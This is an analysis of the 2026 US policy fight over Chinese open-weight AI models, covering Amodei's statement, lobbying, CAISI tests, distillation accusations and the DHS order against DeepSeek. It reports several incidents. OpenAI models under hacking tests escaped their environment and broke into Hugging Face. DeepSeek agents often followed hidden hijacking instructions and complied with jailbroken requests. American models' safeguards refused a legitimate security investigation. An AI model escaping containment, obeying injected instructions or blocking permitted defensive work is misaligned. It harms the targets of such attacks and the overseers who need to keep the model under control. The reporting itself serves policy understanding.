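Anthropic never signed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement late on July 27, hours after Moonshot released K3's weights. Forkast considered the timing calculated, but the three days of criticism Anthropic had faced for not signing would explain it just as well.

"Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," Amodei wrote. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and named two dangers that worried him more than American companies' use of Chinese models.

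His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain lasting military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are open, and the worst model might be one that a lab trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services. His other fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may raise this risk, because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. But he wrote that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about it, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

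Amodei then set out three measures that he and Anthropic support:

- **Chips.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China and should crack down on smuggling. He believes China cannot build more powerful models than America's without American chips.
- **Distillation.** The government should deter industrial-scale copying, which lets Chinese labs get within a few months of the best American models with fewer chips. In a footnote that PPC Land describes, Anthropic admits that it can often identify the accounts only after much of the copying has happened.
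- **Testing.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass through safety tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. To be effective the testing would have to be global, and Amodei thinks China might agree to some of it out of self-interest.

He agreed with the industry letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he feared it would help attackers more, because a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while a defense would take years to roll out. The signatories had made a weaker claim about safeguards than the one he disputed, writing only that openness "may be" an important path to safety. But they wrote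 without qualification that open models "broaden defensive capability".

### Who would gain

Sacks and the startups charged that the closed labs would profit from a ban, had been asking for one, and were using safety as a pretext. Amodei conceded that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition", but said that had never been his goal.

Chinese open-weight models threaten the US companies' business. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in mid-July the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, were all Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, so its rankings probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market. Still, one investor told Axios that open models could eventually handle 95% of companies' queries and leave OpenAI and Anthropic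 the hardest 5%.

The labs also had their own models to protect, since a government with the power to ban Kimi might later ban Claude. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggested that OpenAI might fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. OpenAI had just had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's best models had been forced off the market in June.

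If Anthropic's financial interest discredits its argument, the same is true of nearly everyone else's. Sacks is an AI investor, and the companies on the other side also had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and some of its biggest customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are trying to depend on it less. Microsoft rents out computers to run other companies' models. Replit, which builds on models it doesn't make, wanted Chinese competition to "apply some price pressure", as its president told Forlini. Some American firms had built on Moonshot's earlier work. Cursor based its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, and Thinking Machines used that model's outputs to train its own, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

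### Who asked for restrictions

Anthropic's public record contains no request for a ban, and the measures Amodei proposed largely repeat what the company had been telling the government since 2025. OpenAI proposed banning some Chinese models from certain data centers in March 2025, but in July 2026 a spokesperson said that "advances in Chinese open-weight models are not an argument against openness", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. The spokesperson wanted a national framework for evaluating new models, but OpenAI had not explained how open models would fit into it.

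On July 23 reporters pressed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about a ban. He told them "we really believe in access" and that "having more models is a good thing". Forlini, who was there, took this as opposition to a ban, though Brockman did not explicitly oppose one. Semafor reported that an OpenAI executive had warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology.

Five unnamed people told The New York Times that both OpenAI and Anthropic had privately lobbied for restrictions. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading labs "or their allies" brought the administration an idea to ban open-source models every three to five months.

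The Times account is stronger than the Axios one because it has more sources and names both companies. The Axios source named no lab, and an ally could be an investor or a think tank. The source also warned that the measures under discussion would have a chilling effect on American companies, so the source probably opposed the measures. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, and PPC Land repeated the claim from Axios without confirming it.

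The public and private accounts could both be true, depending on what counts as a ban. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would effectively prevent Americans from accessing its models without a license. If a lobbyist asked for that as punishment for distillation, Anthropic could still truthfully write that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Amodei called for "policy interventions to deter this behavior" without saying which, so his statement doesn't rule out such a request.

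Lobbying disclosures can't settle the question because they report a company's total spending without breaking it down by request. They do show that the closed labs were far from the biggest spenders. The figures below, for April to June 2026, come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 | Signed the July 24 letter? |
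| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | nearly $6 million | at launch |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million | over the weekend |
| Microsoft | about $3 million | at launch |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | no |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | at launch |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | over the weekend |

Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together spent more than three times as much on lobbying as OpenAI and Anthropic, though those three companies lobby on many other subjects. Anthropic's spending grew 26% in three months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

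Election donations were much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that more than $180 million was given to industry-affiliated political groups before the midterms. The donors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Brockman, but also Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm was among the letter's first signatories. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much money supported restrictions on open models.

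### Whether a ban would reduce the danger

Whether open models are dangerous is a separate question from the labs' motives. Uren opposes a ban but still thought the danger was serious. He cited research from May showing that people can quickly strip the safeguards from open-weight models, and a British government report that put the best open models four to seven months behind the closed ones.

An incident in July 2026 gave both sides an argument. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with safeguards off, when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The break-in showed what anyone might do with a capable open model after removing its safeguards. But when Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading American models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.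 The company instead ran the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. A ban on business use would have denied Hugging Face that tool, while any criminal with a copy could have kept using it.

Anthropic had made a similar argument about its own models in June, when it objected to the government's restriction of Fable 5 on the grounds that other models offered the same capability, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. One difference that matters to Amodei is that Anthropic can withdraw a model it sells access to, while Moonshot can't recall K3.

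A ban would address some dangers better than Amodei acknowledged. If a Chinese model had a hidden flaw, it would harm the legitimate American businesses that used the model, and keeping it out of their systems would protect them. That argument requires evidence of a flaw, or at least a use too critical to risk one. A ban is less suited to preventing distillation. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) observed that the government's complaint was about fraudulent access and smuggled chips rather than open weights. Sanctions might still deter copying by driving away Moonshot's customers and investors, but they wouldn't remove K3 from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.

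Mandatory testing fits Amodei's fear of misuse better than a ban does, and it would also apply to Anthropic. In June the company had proposed letting the government block advanced models that fail independent tests, with penalties tied to a developer's global revenue. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposed that access to the American market could depend on passing such tests. A Chinese model that failed would then be banned in practice because of its test results rather than its origin.

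Open developers would probably find such tests harder to pass. A closed lab can add filters around a dangerous model, watch who uses it and fix problems after release. An open developer can't rely on any of that once people have the weights, so testers would have to judge the model with its safeguards removed. GPT-5.6 Sol might therefore pass a test that an equally capable open model would fail. If the tests measure what a malicious user could do with each model, the different results would reflect a real difference in risk, though they would also be worth a great deal of money to OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei spoke favorably of exempting less capable models, including those from startups and universities, which would spare most small developers.

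## What the government did, 2025 to December 2026

By December 2026 the federal government had tested Chinese models, accused Chinese labs of copying American models and ordered DeepSeek out of its civilian agencies. It had not stopped American businesses or individuals from using Chinese open-weight models. Several of these steps match an AI company's request, but that is weak evidence of the companies' influence, because governors, members of Congress and security agencies often wanted the same things, sometimes earlier.

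| Request | Who made it and when | Outcome by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep some Chinese models out of Tier I data centers | OpenAI, March 2025 | Lapsed when the diffusion rule ended in May 2025 |
| Test foreign models for security risks | Anthropic and OpenAI, March 2025 | CAISI has published tests since September 2025 |
| Stop sales of the H20 chip to China | Anthropic, March 2025 | Granted in April 2025, reversed that July |
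| Help the labs fight distillation | OpenAI and Anthropic, February 2026 | White House memo in April, agencies' advisory in September |
| Take DeepSeek off federal systems | Senators, early 2025 | Ordered for civilian agencies in July 2026 |

### Early bans and the H20

Governors began restricting DeepSeek weeks before OpenAI wrote to the White House. Texas acted first. New York banned the app from state devices and networks on February 10, 2025, and Virginia followed a day later, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, cited foreign surveillance and censorship. OpenAI's March paper can't have prompted these restrictions, and DeepSeek was already an easy political target when Lehane wrote it.

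The government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China within six weeks of Anthropic asking it to, then agreed to allow them. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the chip to China. In July the administration promised to grant the licenses. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received 25% of the proceeds. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had pressed Trump in person to allow sales. Anthropic and Nvidia had both cited the contest with China to support their opposing requests.

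### The AI Action Plan and CAISI's tests

The administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on July 23, 2025. The plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for "potential security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence", including back doors, and to check whether they repeat CCP talking points, but it does not ban the models. It also encourages American developers to release open models, on the grounds that they have geostrategic value. Meta had argued for this in 2024, and Altman had endorsed it before the Senate in May 2025.

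The passage on testing is hard to trace to one company. It closely resembles OpenAI's request that the government check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence", but Anthropic had asked for tests of foreign models a week before OpenAI did. The Commerce Department had also already used almost the same words in June, when it turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI, and "malign influence" is a common phrase in Washington.

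A less noticed passage in the plan's infrastructure chapter comes closer to OpenAI's proposed ban. It calls for an American computing stack built on American products, and for the infrastructure behind advanced AI to be free of technology from foreign adversaries, "including software". That could be read to cover a Chinese model running in an American data center, but the passage doesn't mention models, and its examples are energy and telecommunications. OpenAI had written about data centers in Tier I countries, a category that no longer existed by then.

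Anthropic welcomed the plan in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* (2025) and wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's own submission. This overlap does not prove that the submission influenced the plan. Anthropic's main objection was to the decision to allow sales of the H20 chip to China, which officials had announced about a week earlier. Anthropic thought these sales would waste an American advantage that the government had promised in the plan to protect.

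CAISI published its first results on September 30, 2025. Its staff downloaded the weights of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and ran them on CAISI's own servers, so the tests measured the models rather than DeepSeek's hosted service. The staff used 19 benchmarks to compare these models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4.

The security results were the most damaging. R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording prompts to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads during a task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the leading American models. DeepSeek's models repeated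 misleading CCP narratives four times as often as the American models. They also had no clear price advantage, since GPT-5-mini performed about as well as the best of them at 35% lower cost on average.

These numbers support Anthropic's claim about R1's weak refusals, and they come from a larger test than Anthropic's own 24 questions. They don't support OpenAI's comparison with Huawei, because CAISI did not report finding a planted flaw. Poor safety training would explain the jailbreaking and hijacking results as well as malice would. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", which is broader than the evidence. Hijacking is a serious problem for a firm that lets an R1 agent read strangers' email, but much less of a worry for one that uses the model to sort its own old invoices.

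CAISI later tested other Chinese models. It found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but far less so in English, which suggests that testing a model in one language can give the wrong impression of how it behaves in another.

Some officials wanted more than testing. According to Axios, the administration considered four restrictions on Chinese models in 2025 and dropped all of them. Axios did not connect any of the four to a particular company.

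### Distillation

The government followed the companies' requests most closely on distillation. In April 2026, two months after OpenAI's memo to the House and Anthropic's report on fraudulent accounts, Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing entities based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale. He promised that the government would share information with the AI companies, help them coordinate, work with them on best practices and look for ways to hold foreign actors accountable. This was roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic had requested.

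This is also where company influence is most plausible. The labs hold the account records that show who queried their models and how often, and officials would struggle to describe the copying in detail without those records. Both companies had said they were passing information to the government. Still, they could have supplied evidence for the policy without writing it, and intelligence agencies have their own ways of learning what Chinese labs do.

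In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of covert copying but did not object to the release of open weights. This position allowed for penalties against a particular lab without a general rule against Chinese open models. In August, however, the press reported that the administration had dropped its plans for sanctions and trade bans.

The Miami Herald reported in June 2026 that the United States had added nothing to the Entity List since October 2025, and that the Commerce Department would not directly explain why. The reason may be the trade truce that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to that same October, in which case the truce did more than the open letters to protect Chinese labs from sanctions.

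An Entity List listing might have achieved less than people assumed in July. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, was already on the list when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. The list restricts what Americans may supply to a company, and someone who downloads free weights supplies the company with very little.

On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The agencies wrote that since at least late 2024 the six had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.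 Saying that the Chinese government likely knew about the extraction is a much weaker charge than saying that it directed it. The advisory backed the American companies' complaint but imposed no penalty.

Officials also made stronger claims about how much the copying mattered than the published evidence supported. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters (2026) quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

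On September 12, four days after the advisory, Amodei published an essay asking for further measures against China. By then the government had publicly adopted Anthropic's account of distillation, but it was still allowing the chip sales that Amodei had opposed for more than a year.

### The order against DeepSeek

The strictest measure against a Chinese model developer was a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. DHS issued it on July 24, 2026, the day Nvidia, Microsoft and others published their letter in defense of open weights. The order became public on October 19, when the government released a Federal Register notice and Johnson (2026) reported it in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*.

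DHS used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under it, a council of federal agencies reviews suppliers that may threaten national security and recommends whether to exclude them. DHS can then issue an order for civilian agencies, while defense and intelligence officials decide for their own agencies. The government had barely used this power before. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) reported the first order in September 2025, seven years after Congress passed the law.

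The order mainly requires civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and to either remove the products they already have or ask for an exception. Agencies must apply for an exception within 60 days and give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical mission. CISA decides whether to grant it. If counted from July 24, the 60 days ended on September 22, about four weeks before the public knew about the order, but Bot Mutiny points out that the notice doesn't explain how to count them.

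Most of DHS's reasons concern the hosted service. The main one is the argument Lehane had made, that Chinese law exposes users' data to the authorities. DHS also cites research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. It says only that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". It describes DeepSeek as "privately-owned", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the company as "state-controlled".

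The order nevertheless reaches well beyond the app. It covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase that DHS does not define. The phrase plainly includes a chatbot that sends queries to DeepSeek's servers, and probably a tool that runs downloaded R1 weights in Virginia. It is harder to apply to a contractor's product that runs on one of the versions of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, or to an otherwise ordinary payroll program that a programmer wrote partly with a DeepSeek model. Read literally, the phrase covers the payroll program too.

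The answer matters to contractors because, according to Mayer Brown (2025), companies whose federal contracts include the standard clause on these orders must monitor for new ones. A cautious contractor would probably drop anything derived from DeepSeek. The order does not distinguish between the app and the model, although Microsoft's president had done so in 2025.

The order exempts national security systems and systems that handle the most sensitive intelligence. A December 2025 law had already dealt with DeepSeek on intelligence systems, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites TechCrunch's reporting. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) points out that the order doesn't apply to private businesses or individuals. The order also targets only DeepSeek, so an agency that replaced R1 with Qwen or Kimi would comply, even though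 the September advisory accused the makers of both.

Nothing public shows that an AI company asked for this order. The order is closer to the government ban that TechRadar attributed to OpenAI in March 2025 than to anything OpenAI wrote. A competitor could still have reported DeepSeek without the public finding out. The council can accept referrals from outside the government, according to Inside Government Contracts, and its recommendations are not published, according to Mayer Brown.

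OpenAI may have contributed indirectly. DHS cites a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, possibly *DeepSeek Unmasked* (April 2025), which drew on information from OpenAI about distillation. But DHS does not list distillation among the risks, so even if this is the report it cites, OpenAI's information would have had little to do with the stated grounds.

The council has to give an affected company 30 days to respond to a recommendation. If it kept to that schedule, it made this recommendation by about June 24, three weeks before Moonshot released K3. The release therefore can't have started the case, though it may have sped up the signing.

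China's Foreign Ministry answered that Beijing opposes "overstretching of the concept of national security", according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). DeepSeek did not immediately comment. The week before, Beijing had proposed its own export limits on certain advanced AI models, which could cut off Americans' access to future Chinese models.

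Congress had been considering similar steps since early 2025. One Senate bill would have the White House budget office write rules for removing DeepSeek from executive agencies. It covers the DeepSeek app and any successor "application or service" from High-Flyer or a company it owns, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. The bill is narrower than the DHS order because a contractor's tool built on downloaded weights is not obviously a High-Flyer service. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, is broader. It would have the same supply-chain council list AI from foreign adversaries, which could include Qwen and Kimi, and keep federal agencies from using it. Senator Josh Hawley's bill went furthest and would prohibit importing AI technology from China. He introduced it in January 2025, before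 OpenAI or Anthropic had sent the White House anything.

### The House report

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP published the results of an investigation they began in April. The committees collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, and consulted "frontier AI developers", whom the chairmen's foreword doesn't name.

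The committees found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy. Much of this use is hard to track, because a company can download a model, adapt it and build it into a product under another name. Businesses choose the models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and the committees found that no American open model competes on those terms. They agreed with the labs that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and added that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese ones. They also warned that ordinary evaluations may miss some of the ways Chinese models differ in behavior and security, which is a problem for those who had proposed testing as the alternative to a ban.

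The most alarming evidence the chairmen cite is a September report from an American developer that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, at about the level of Mythos Preview, which its American maker had held back as too dangerous five months earlier. They conclude that nobody can still assume that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. But matching a five-month-old model puts Zhipu about five months behind, which is little different from six. It matters more that anyone can download Zhipu's model and, by the chairmen's account, strip its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The developer that compared the model with Mythos also had a commercial interest in the matter. The government's own finding was more modest. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable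 open-weight model so far.

The chairmen also cite a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The break-ins illustrate both the misuse that Amodei feared and his reason for doubting that a ban would help.

The committees grouped their recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, finding out which models are running where, sharing information about threats, imposing costs on "illicit extraction", and setting lasting rules with allies. None of the headings mentions a ban on private use. The heading on extraction is the closest to what OpenAI and Anthropic had been asking for since February. Acting on it could mean returning to the kind of sanctions that the administration had reportedly dropped in August.
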